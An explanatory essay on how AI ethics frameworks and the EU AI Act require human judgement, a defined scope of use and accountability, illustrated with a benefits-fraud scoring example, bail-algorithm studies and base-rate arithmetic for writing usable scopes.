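# Human Judgement, Defined Scope and Accountability in the Use of AI Systems

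## What the frameworks ask for, and what the terms mean

Most ethical guidelines and laws on artificial intelligence (AI) make the same three demands of an organisation that wants to use an AI system for something important: a person must exercise judgement over what the system produces, the organisation must state what the system is for, and someone must answer for the result. Governments and international bodies wrote most of the texts discussed here between 2019 and 2024, for settings as different as military intelligence and hiring. The European Union has made these demands law, although its strictest duties do not apply yet.

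To illustrate the terms, suppose a city's benefits office buys software that scores housing-benefit claims from 0 to 100 by how closely they resemble past fraudulent claims. Claims above 80 go to a caseworker, who can pay the claim, ask for documents or stop the payment. A woman whose claim scores 91 loses her benefit for three months, although she did nothing wrong.

*Human judgement* is the caseworker's own assessment of the claim, made with the power to reach a different result from the machine's. A caseworker who reads the file closely but may not pay any claim above 90 is not exercising judgement in this sense, and neither is one who has the power but accepts the machine's result without assessing the claim. *Human oversight* is wider and covers all the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. An analyst who checks every month whether the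 tool has begun to flag one district too often, and who can switch it off, oversees the system without judging any claims.

The *scope of use* consists of the stated tasks, users, people affected, conditions and actions for which the office has approved the tool, along with its exclusions. Here, the office might approve the tool only for housing-benefit claims and only for trained fraud caseworkers, and let them use a score to refer a claim to a person but not to stop a payment on the score alone. EU law has a narrower term, *intended purpose*, for the use that the seller specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. An office may approve less than the seller advertises or, at its own risk, more. The software company is the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its name. The benefits office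 is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

Responsibility, accountability and liability are close in meaning, and people often use them interchangeably. *Responsibility* links a person to a task or an outcome. The caseworker was responsible for deciding the claim, and afterwards one can ask whether it is fair to hold her responsible for the wrong decision. *Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can pass judgement and impose consequences, so the head of the fraud team may be accountable to an auditor for a decision she never saw. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. The office itself may be liable even if no one in it did anything blameworthy.

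### The texts

The US Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), a guide for staff of the American intelligence agencies, sets out the most detailed version of the three demands as a list of questions, though it states that it is "not a checklist". It accompanies six general commitments, the US Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, which include applying human judgement to what the technology suggests, especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, made both public in July 2020 with a news release, *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), which credited data scientists and privacy officers with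 drafting the framework together.

Staff who follow the framework have to settle "at what points, if any" a decision requires a human. Agencies use AI for everything from basic business tasks to highly sensitive analysis, and the assessed risk determines whether and how far a person gets involved. Staff also have to decide when that person steps in, which might be before analysts use the results or only before the outputs go on to some further use. They then have to identify the *accountable humans*, the named people designated to answer for the system or its decisions, and find out whether those people know they have been designated. In a large organisation, someone can be named on a form without having read it. Staff also have to consider what qualifications the role requires, how it passes to a successor, what its holder needs to know to judge the system's accuracy, and whether adding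 an accountable human might introduce biases of its own.

The US Intelligence Community wants documentation of an AI system's purpose, the uses it is not meant for, its design and its limitations. The stated reason is that this documentation later helps staff decide whether the system suits a purpose nobody originally had in mind. Staff must also establish who will receive complaints that the system no longer meets the framework, and whether that person has the authority to modify, limit or stop it.

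In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI, which its *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* lists as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. Systems will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department will test their safety, security and effectiveness "within those defined uses" for as long as the systems exist. It will also build in a way to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

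The wording changed before the department adopted the principles. They began as a 2019 proposal by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Under the proposal's supporting document, *AI Principles*, human beings were to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use "and outcomes" of AI systems. The adopted text omits "outcomes", and the department did not explain why in its announcement. The difference is only one word, but it matters in the benefits case. A caseworker who is responsible for her use of the score has to show that she used it properly. If she is responsible for the outcome, she also has to answer for three months of unpaid rent, even if she followed every rule. The intelligence agencies kept the broader version. Under ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive to all of them, staff remain responsible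 and accountable for the "analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive from AI.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted general AI principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The 2019 version called for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". The revised version refers to human agency and oversight, and links them to the risks of using a system outside its intended purpose or misusing it, deliberately or not. So the OECD now treats use outside the intended scope as one of the problems oversight should catch. The principles hold "AI actors" accountable according to their roles.

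The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, agreed in the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that it should always be possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to physical persons or existing legal entities, which rules out the AI system itself. The Defense Innovation Board took the same view because AI systems are tools without legal or moral agency. Under the Recommendation, people may hand control to an AI system in limited contexts because it does the job better, but that choice remains a human one, and as a rule nobody should hand over life-and-death decisions.

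The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a short list of practices and applies its strictest duties to *high-risk AI systems*, which fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems for sensitive fields listed in an annex, such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The second is systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. Some other systems, including chatbots, carry transparency duties, but most carry few duties or none. A separate chapter covers providers of general-purpose models. The benefits tool would most likely count as high-risk if its score feeds into decisions to grant, stop or reclaim a benefit.

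For high-risk systems, the Act makes the three demands duties of particular parties. The provider must state the intended purpose and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out. The Act is the only binding text in this group, but it does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which is the field the two American texts were written for.

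A provider's statement of purpose can also determine whether the strict duties apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies when a part of a product counts as a "safety component", which is one way a system can fall into the high-risk category. The test is whether the system's intended purpose, as "determined by the provider", is to protect people or property from harm. A system intended solely for convenience or efficiency does not qualify. This gives providers some incentive to claim less of a safety role for their products. However, the provider's stated purpose is not always decisive. The same regulation bans systems that produce non-consensual intimate images, including systems sold for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

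### Why the demands come as a set

The benefits office example shows why it does not work for an organisation to adopt only one of the three demands. The figures in the example are invented.

Suppose 5% of housing-benefit claims are fraudulent, and in the provider's tests the tool flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 475, so about 46% of flagged claims are fraudulent. The office, short of staff, then runs the same tool on disability claims, where only 0.5% are fraudulent. Even if the tool flags fraudulent and honest claims at the same rates as before, it now flags 40 fraudulent claims and about 498 honest ones out of 10,000, so only about 7% of flagged claims are fraudulent. The Pentagon's phrase "within those defined uses" matters because a test result for one use is very little evidence of how well the same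 software will work in another.

When the test results no longer apply, the reviewer's judgement goes wrong too. A caseworker who has learned that nearly half of the flags are right will be more suspicious of flagged disability claimants than the numbers now justify. She cannot correct for this unless someone tells her which claims the provider tested the tool on. The Defense Innovation Board made the general point by comparing responsibility to consent, which must be voluntary, intentional and informed. On this view, commanders and operators can bear responsibility for a system only if they have had the relevant training and know how the system behaves.

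Suppose a tool sold for housing benefit is used for disability claims, and a claimant complains. The provider replies that it sold a tool for housing benefit, the caseworker that she followed the procedure, and her manager that a human reviewed every case. If a written scope names the person who may extend it, responsibility lies with whoever extended the tool to disability claims without a new test. Without a written scope, all three have a decent defence. The Defense Innovation Board observed that organisations often trace responsibility only after something has gone wrong, "when it is too late", and urged the department to settle the matter from the outset with vendors, contractors and programme managers.

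A written scope, in turn, has little effect unless somebody notices when the system has left it. The Board expected noticing to become harder as more components of a system come from machine learning.

### How much "appropriate" leaves open

When the Pentagon's principles appeared, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told PBS she worried they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", because the word "appropriate" is open to many interpretations. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, answered that the wording was deliberately broad, to avoid binding soldiers to specific restrictions that could become outdated.

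The drafters took a fuller reason from a 2016 statement by the American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation argued that no single level of human judgement is right for every weapon. The right level depends on what the weapon does, how the operator interacts with it, how close civilians are, the kind of risk and the mission, and it will keep changing with new technology. The Defense Innovation Board extended this reasoning to all of the department's uses of AI, including personnel, healthcare and logistics.

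This is a convincing argument against fixing one level for every system. A score that sorts incoming post and a score that stops someone's rent do not need the same scrutiny. But the argument gives no reason to leave the level open for a particular system on the day someone approves it, when its function, surroundings and risk are supposed to be known. Suchman's complaint is strongest at that point, because the five principles do not name anyone who must decide what is appropriate for a given system, or require that person to write the decision down. The intelligence agencies' questions come closer to doing this. An agency that answers them has recorded where a human is involved and who that person is, although it can still answer them badly.

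### Which texts bind, and from when

The OECD and UNESCO texts are recommendations. Governments that accept them make a political commitment, but a claimant who loses her benefit cannot sue under either text. The Pentagon's principles are the department's own policy. Its leadership decides whether to enforce them, and their adoption does not show that military projects follow them.

The Intelligence Community's framework is harder to classify because it is on its face voluntary guidance, but Congress has referred to it in statute. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the Director of National Intelligence to keep AI policies consistent with the ethics principles and framework "or any successor guidance". Amendments in December 2025 did not change that clause, as the current text in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial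 Intelligence Policies, Standards* confirms. ODNI's 2025 directive goes further. It makes following guidance such as the framework a minimum safeguard and requires that staff be able to challenge and reject an AI system's recommendations.

That directive's rules on risk management rest on a 2024 presidential memorandum, which President Trump rescinded in June 2026. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for respecting civil liberties and orders agencies to bring their policies into line with it. It does not mention the 2020 principles of either the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The statute still names the ethics framework but sets no conditions on what a successor must contain, so the Director could replace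 the framework with something weaker and still comply with that clause. So far the visible change is to the name, which the agencies' index page, the US Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics*, now lists as the "Super Intelligence Ethics Framework". A September 2026 executive order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" in official documents.

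The AI Act binds providers and deployers directly, but in stages. Under the original Article 113, reproduced in the *EU AI Act*, most of the high-risk duties would have applied from August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties. The European Union's reasons were that the technical standards, which are supposed to show providers how to comply, were late, and so were the national bodies that check compliance. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The new timetable is as follows.

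| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; enforcement powers of national market surveillance authorities |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
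| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives both new high-risk dates. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the date for stand-alone systems and when the new bans start. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendment did not suspend any duty that already applied.

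Until December 2027, therefore, the Act does not oblige the benefits office to assign a competent person to oversee the scoring tool, although data protection and administrative law still apply. The Act already requires some attention to whether staff understand the systems they work with, but the July amendment also loosened that duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, a change the European Union justified by citing the burden on smaller firms.

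## Why a human should judge: the arguments and their weak points

People give at least five reasons for wanting a human to judge cases that a machine could decide. It helps to consider each reason separately, because evidence against one may not weaken another, and some require much less human involvement than their supporters suppose.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

The best-known statement of this argument is that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". It appears in a photograph of a typed page that circulates online. People usually attribute the page to an IBM training manual from 1979.

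The attribution to IBM is weak. Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that a Twitter user first posted the image in February 2017. That user said the page came from internal IBM training in 1979, and later said that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, but this proves little because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. IBM's website now carries the quotation in *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), labelled "IBM Training Manual, 1979" with no further source. The evidence is therefore one photograph and the word of the person who posted it. The page may well be genuine, but nobody has shown that it was ever IBM policy.

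The argument cannot rely on IBM's authority. Its premise is that when a decision harms someone, somebody must be able to explain it and take the consequences if it was wrong. A machine might print an explanation, but nobody can discipline, fine or dismiss the machine. The conclusion is that a human must make the decision.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises establish only that every decision needs a person who answers for it, and that person need not be the one who made it. The head of the fraud team in the benefits office already answers for her caseworkers' decisions. She could answer for a scoring tool in much the same way if she approved its use, knew how often it was wrong and had the power to switch it off.

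Defenders of the argument can reply that answering for a system is different from answering for a case. If a claimant asks why she lost her rent money, the head of the team can explain why the office bought the tool and give its error rate, but can't explain this decision unless somebody has looked at the claim. Responsibility could also spread until nobody has it. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, said that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". Naming a caseworker for every decision would prevent this.

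This reply is somewhat persuasive, but an office could address it without having a person review every claim. It could make one named official accountable for the tool and require her to have someone examine any claim that leads to a complaint. Naming a caseworker on every decision may even be worse if she has no time to assess the claims and takes the blame for results she did not really choose.

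### Circumstances nobody foresaw

Suppose the benefits office stops payments automatically when a claimant fails to return a form within 28 days. A woman spends five weeks in hospital after a car accident and misses the deadline. The software records when the form arrived but not why it was late. In the data she looks the same as a claimant who threw the form away, so the software has to treat them alike, however many past cases the provider trained it on.

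*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the criminal courts, expresses this in symbols. A machine's prediction is f(X), a function of the recorded facts X. A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant facts that the machine does not have and ε is noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner. The argument from particular cases is that a person should judge because some cases depend on U, which a person can notice and weigh properly, while rules and trained models work only from X.

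Adding a field for hospital stays would only cover a circumstance that somebody has already come across. The next claimant may have missed the deadline because a violent partner hid her post. Software that reads documents is a more serious challenge. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada under which an AI tool reads hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment-benefit cases and drafts a ruling for a human referee to sign or revise. Such a tool can take in a hospital letter without a field designed for it, but only if somebody has put the letter in the file. A caseworker who makes a phone call might find out about the accident anyway.

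The main objection to the argument is about ε. The discretion that lets a caseworker excuse the woman in hospital also lets her be harsher with someone whose accent she dislikes. The most influential evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The researchers chose bail because the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant will do if released, and they trained an algorithm on past cases to make the same prediction. They mainly counted failures to appear in court, along with other kinds of crime.

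Such a comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers could therefore use the defendants released by lenient judges to see how people whom a stricter judge would have jailed behave. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions. In their simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time.

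The details count against trusting judges to read the individual case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release dangerous defendants whose charge was minor. A model that merely imitated the judges did better than they did, using only the recorded facts. If the judges had on balance made good use of what they saw in the courtroom, removing that information should have made the decisions worse. Mullainathan, one of the study's authors, has also written that the same judge will treat cases differently from one day to the next.

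The gains were simulated, and they depend partly on what one thinks judges are trying to achieve. The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about judges' aims. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk, and that letting an algorithm decide where they made those mistakes improved outcomes. When the algorithm made every decision, the results were ambiguous and depended on which policy goals one preferred.

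Much also depends on the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a simple points system based on age and criminal history. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation in each of 1,891 hearings. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The recommendations alone did worse than the judge, largely because following them would have meant cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model tried as a substitute, now an old one, also did worse.

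There is some evidence that good judges use U well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, a minority of whom made better decisions than the algorithm they were overriding. These judges were less likely to release people when the offence had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts very little. With so few judges, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the value of discretion depends on which judge has it.

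The bail studies are good evidence against relying on unaided human prediction. They are less relevant to the woman in hospital, because her case involves no prediction. Her caseworker has to decide whether five weeks in hospital excuse a late form, and nothing that happens afterwards will show whether the decision was right. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue more generally, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, that machines should not take over decisions just because humans are flawed, since decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. That seems right, but two caseworkers can also disagree about what counts as an excuse, and then the claimant's rent depends on which of them handles her case.

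### A hearing by someone who can understand

The dignity argument would hold even if machines were proven to decide more accurately than people. The argument is that anyone who imposes a serious loss on a person owes her a hearing, where she can give her reasons and try to change the result. The listener must understand those reasons, which on this view means grasping what it is to lose a home, for example, and a machine only processes the words, so the listener must be human. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives this idea some legal form by granting people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way.

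The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that no such general right can be justified. He notes that people design, train and test all these systems, so a right to human involvement means little unless it means involvement after the machine has classified someone. He then asks what this later involvement would achieve.

On dignity, Huq thinks his opponents assume without justification that a human decision-maker treats people with more respect than a machine does. A claimant in an overstretched welfare office may have to describe her failings to a hurried stranger who takes a dislike to her. A machine would not dislike her, and Huq mentions a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He suspects that the demand for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share.

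The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got a correct result only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that a single rescued applicant is a poor guide to what human review does across all applicants. In an invented example, an office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of the wrongly refused claimants and 200 of the rightly refused ones appeal, and the reviewer decides 80% of the appeals in each group correctly. She corrects 40 mistakes and makes 40 new ones, so the total stays at 100. Huq expects who appeals in practice to depend more on money and education than on merit. He also points to federal sentencing in the United States, where differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court gave them more discretion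 from 2005.

Huq adds that a reviewer often has no more discretion than the software. If the regulation sets a limit of 28 days with no exceptions, a caseworker isn't allowed to excuse the woman in hospital either. If the data lack something important, he would rather fix the data for everyone than correct one case at a time. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. Such a decision would come from a system with sound training data that meets the industry's standards of performance.

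This case is mostly about the total number of errors, which is one weakness. In the example above, the total stays at 100, but the number of people who wrongly go without the benefit drops from 100 to 60, while 40 people receive money they should not have. For a benefit that pays the rent, many people would accept that exchange. Huq would answer that money paid to the wrong person is money that someone in need does not get. That is fair, but the question then is how to weigh the two harms.

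Huq also limits his conclusion to high-volume decisions with plenty of historical data, and he accepts that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component. Deciding whether a hospital stay is a good enough excuse has such a component. He concedes in a footnote that he has no complete answer to the view that the state's moral claim on citizens depends on letting them take part. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, accept the need for checks on whole systems but argue that individuals should also have a right to contest a decision.

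Huq argues persuasively that human review is an unreliable way to reduce errors, but the dignity argument does not depend on reducing errors. He does show, against that argument, that a human's presence is not enough, because a claimant has not had a hearing if the official has two minutes and isn't listening.

### A power given to an official

Suppose a statute lets a benefits officer stop a payment if she is satisfied that the claimant had no good excuse. The legislature has then chosen her to make that decision. Officials have only the powers that the law gives them, and they generally cannot delegate those powers without permission. If the software in effect settles the matter, the officer has delegated her power, even if she signs the letter. So she has to decide the case herself, however accurate the software is.

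American courts have moved partly in this direction, although on constitutional grounds. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may not use an algorithmic risk score as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. Huq thinks the constitutional right to a jury would probably prevent a machine from deciding facts about guilt.

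It can be hard to tell whether an official has kept her power or handed it on. In Nevada, the referee formally makes the decision, but according to AUSPUBLAW, the plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the draft signs it, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the referee reached her own view.

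The obvious objection is that a legislature can change the law. If it can give a power to an officer, it can usually also authorise software to exercise that power, and Article 22 of the GDPR allows national law to authorise fully automated decisions with suitable safeguards. So the argument shows that a human must decide under the present wording, but gives no reason to keep that wording. Requiring a new statute is still useful, because the agency has to explain publicly what it wants to automate and legislators can attach conditions. An ordinary statute also cannot remove some protections, such as jury trial.

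### Catching the machine's mistakes

Perhaps the most common reason for putting a person *in the loop*, so that no decision takes effect without one, is that people will catch the machine's errors. Unlike the arguments from dignity and legal authority, this is an empirical claim, so it depends on experimental evidence.

The argument that human review reduces errors holds only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she mistakenly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes, she must overturn less than 12.5% of its correct outputs for review to help. If the machine is wrong only 5%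 of the time and she still catches half of its mistakes, the limit falls to about 2.6%. The reviewer therefore has to be more careful about overruling the machine as it becomes more accurate.

The early evidence is not encouraging. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. They also cite Ben Green, a critic of oversight policies, who worries that an agency can use a nominal reviewer to justify adopting a flawed algorithm. Supporters of review can fairly reply that an average over many studies does not show how well a trained reviewer with enough time and the right information would do. But they must still show that such a reviewer improves the results and that organisations will employ one.

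Even if the experiments all went against human review, the other arguments for it would remain. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the values that oversight can promote, and none of these is a measure of accuracy.

### Every case, or the whole system

Only the arguments from legal authority and dignity require, as a matter of principle, that a human decide individual cases. Where a statute gives a power to an official, that official must exercise it in every case, even to pay a claim, until the legislature changes the law. The dignity argument covers fewer cases, because a claimant whom the software pays in full and on time has lost nothing and needs no hearing. Offering a hearing to everyone who is about to lose something important would be enough, even if most declined.

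Answerability requires only a human who answers for the whole system, as long as she has the authority to stop it and a duty to investigate complaints. For error correction, a person should be placed wherever tests show that she helps, which might mean checking every case or auditing a random sample each month.

It is harder to say where the argument from particular cases requires a person. Most claims contain nothing unusual, so a person is needed for only a few of them. But the office can't count on the software to pick those out, because the fact that makes a claim unusual may be missing from the data. The woman in hospital, or a friend acting for her, must therefore be able to reach someone with the power to restore the payment.

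*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) argues that the right in Article 22 has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, and proposes involving people before, after and above the loop. In the benefits office, this could mean that experienced caseworkers help decide which claims the tool may score, a person with time to listen hears appeals, and a senior official answers for the tool as a whole.

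## How a scope of use is written

When experienced caseworkers help decide which claims a tool may score, they are helping to write its scope of use. A usable scope is specific enough for someone who did not help write it to tell whether a particular use is allowed, and for a tester to tell what to test. A single sentence about the tool's purpose is rarely specific enough for either.

### The parts of a scope

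Makers of medical devices in the UK must state each device's intended purpose. *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), a guide from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), divides the statement for software into four elements: what the software does and where it fits into a patient's care, which patients it is for, who uses it, and the physical and digital environment in which it runs. For AI tools in general, the eight parts in the table below are easier to work with, and they include the inputs and the events that trigger a new review.

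Stating a tool's task does not specify what people may do with its output. Defining the task as ranking job applications, for example, does not settle whether the employer may reject the bottom half unread. The MHRA treats an intended purpose as vague if the manufacturer does not explain how the output should influence the clinician's decision.

Stating exclusions in a scope of use is useful because the MHRA does not assume them when a manufacturer leaves them out. If a manufacturer does not fully specify the patients a device is for, the agency assumes the largest possible group unless there is evidence to the contrary. It also assumes the widest application if the manufacturer names no patients for whom the device is unsuitable. This seems the right default, because otherwise a manufacturer could sell to everyone and, after an accident, claim to have meant the device for only some of them.

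Suppose a bank buys a tool that ranks CVs. Its first draft of the scope reads, "The tool helps our recruiters find the best candidates quickly and fairly, and a human always stays in control." The table shows how the parts work together in a complete scope for the same tool, and includes questions that the first draft does not answer.

| Part | Complete scope | Question the vague sentence leaves open |
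|---|---|---|
| Task | Rank applications for customer-adviser posts by how closely each CV matches the written requirements | Does "best" mean the closest match, or the person most likely to stay? |
| Users | Recruiters in the central hiring team who have passed the one-day course | May a branch manager run the tool on her own? |
| People affected | Adults from outside the bank who apply for these posts in Ireland | May the bank rank its own staff for promotion? |
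| Inputs | CVs in English, as text files, and the approved requirements; no photographs or social media | What should a recruiter do with a CV in Polish, or a scanned one? |
| Operating conditions | Version 3.2; vacancies with 50 to 1,000 applicants, of whom recruiters expect 10% to 30% to meet the requirements | Do the test results hold for a specialist post for which almost nobody qualifies? |
| Permitted outputs or actions | A ranked list, with the passages behind each score. Recruiters may use it to choose the order in which they read. They read every CV before rejecting anyone, and the tool contacts no applicants | May the bank reject the bottom half unread? |
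| Exclusions | Management posts, apprenticeships, pay, performance reviews and redundancy; any estimate of personality, age or health | Is an apprenticeship close enough to an adviser post? |
| Review triggers | A new version of the tool or its underlying model; a new type of job, language or country; a share of qualified applicants outside 10% to 30%; an upheld complaint of discrimination; twelve months since the last approval. The head of recruitment approves any change in writing, after a new test | Does last year's approval cover this year's software? |

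Two people can read the vague sentence and reach opposite conclusions, even though it isn't false. A manager who rejects 500 of 600 applicants without reading their applications can claim that a human stayed in control because she pressed the button, but she has clearly broken a rule under the complete scope.

A tester can also check the tool against the complete scope by collecting old applications for adviser posts, having several recruiters mark which ones meet the requirements, and seeing where the tool ranks them. No similar test exists for "the best candidates". By the MHRA's rule of thumb, an intended purpose is likely to be inappropriate if the manufacturer cannot gather evidence, or run a trial, to show that the device performs well enough for it.

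A complete scope can still be a bad one. If the written requirements include ten years of unbroken employment, the tool may do exactly what the bank approved and rank mothers returning to work at the bottom of the list. But the requirement is at least written down, so somebody can object to it.

### Why test results do not travel

After the benefits office moved its fraud tool from housing claims to disability claims, most of the tool's flags were wrong. The reason can be expressed in a short formula.

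Suppose a hospital tool raises an alarm when a patient seems to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with sepsis for whom it raises an alarm, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it raises none, is 95%. A nurse who hears an alarm wants to know something different, namely how likely it is that this patient has sepsis. That depends on the *base rate* p, the share of all patients who have it:

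share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The fraction divides the correct alarms by all alarms, correct and false. On wards where 10% of patients have sepsis, correct alarms are 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 of all patients and false alarms are 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. So 0.09 / 0.135, or about 67%, of alarms are correct. The hospital then switches the tool on for all its patients, of whom 0.5% have sepsis. Correct alarms fall to 0.90 × 0.005 = 0.0045, while false alarms rise slightly to 0.05 × 0.995 = 0.04975. Only 0.0045 / 0.05425, or about 8%, of alarms are then correct, although the software, its sensitivity and its specificity have not changed.

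The calculation is simpler with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of sepsis by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. On the high-risk wards, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 2 to 1. Across the hospital, they start at 1 to 199 and rise only to about 1 to 11.

An alarm that is right 8% of the time can still be useful. Among 10,000 patients, the staff would get about 543 alarms and find 45 of the 50 patients with sepsis. That many false alarms is reasonable if each alarm sends a nurse to the bedside, but too many if each one automatically starts a course of strong antibiotics. So it makes little sense to approve an action without knowing the base rate, which is why the bank's scope includes the expected share of qualified applicants.

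Even good scopes often leave out the base rate. The MHRA gives the example of software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. The manufacturer's first statement covers all "patients with diabetes", although the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The MHRA's improved version limits the software to that group, to the first stage of the disease, to trained optometrists and to particular scanners, and gives a minimum sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 88%. This version is far better, but an optometrist still can't use it to work out how often a positive result will be right. If 10% of the patients she scans have the disease, about 47% of positive results will be right, but if 2% do, only about 14% will be. The statement also doesn't specify whether she may send a patient home after a negative result.

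Sensitivity and specificity can change too. In another of the MHRA's examples, a manufacturer writes a clear purpose for software that helps general practitioners detect gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. But specialist radiographers took the test images at one specialist centre with one type of ultrasound machine. The patients were aged 43 to 79, and more than 80% were women. A general practitioner with a cheaper scanner may produce worse images, and no formula can correct for that because nobody has measured the effect. The manufacturer has to run a new study with general practitioners and narrow the age range to 45 to 75, and it gets authorisation two years late.

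### Legal and technical forms

In EU law, the scope a provider sets for an AI system is called its intended purpose. The AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, include the specific context and conditions of use. Sales material counts too, so if the brochure for a CV tool promises automatic rejections, the provider cannot simply rely on a manual that permits only ranking. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a high score on some other task does not count as performance.

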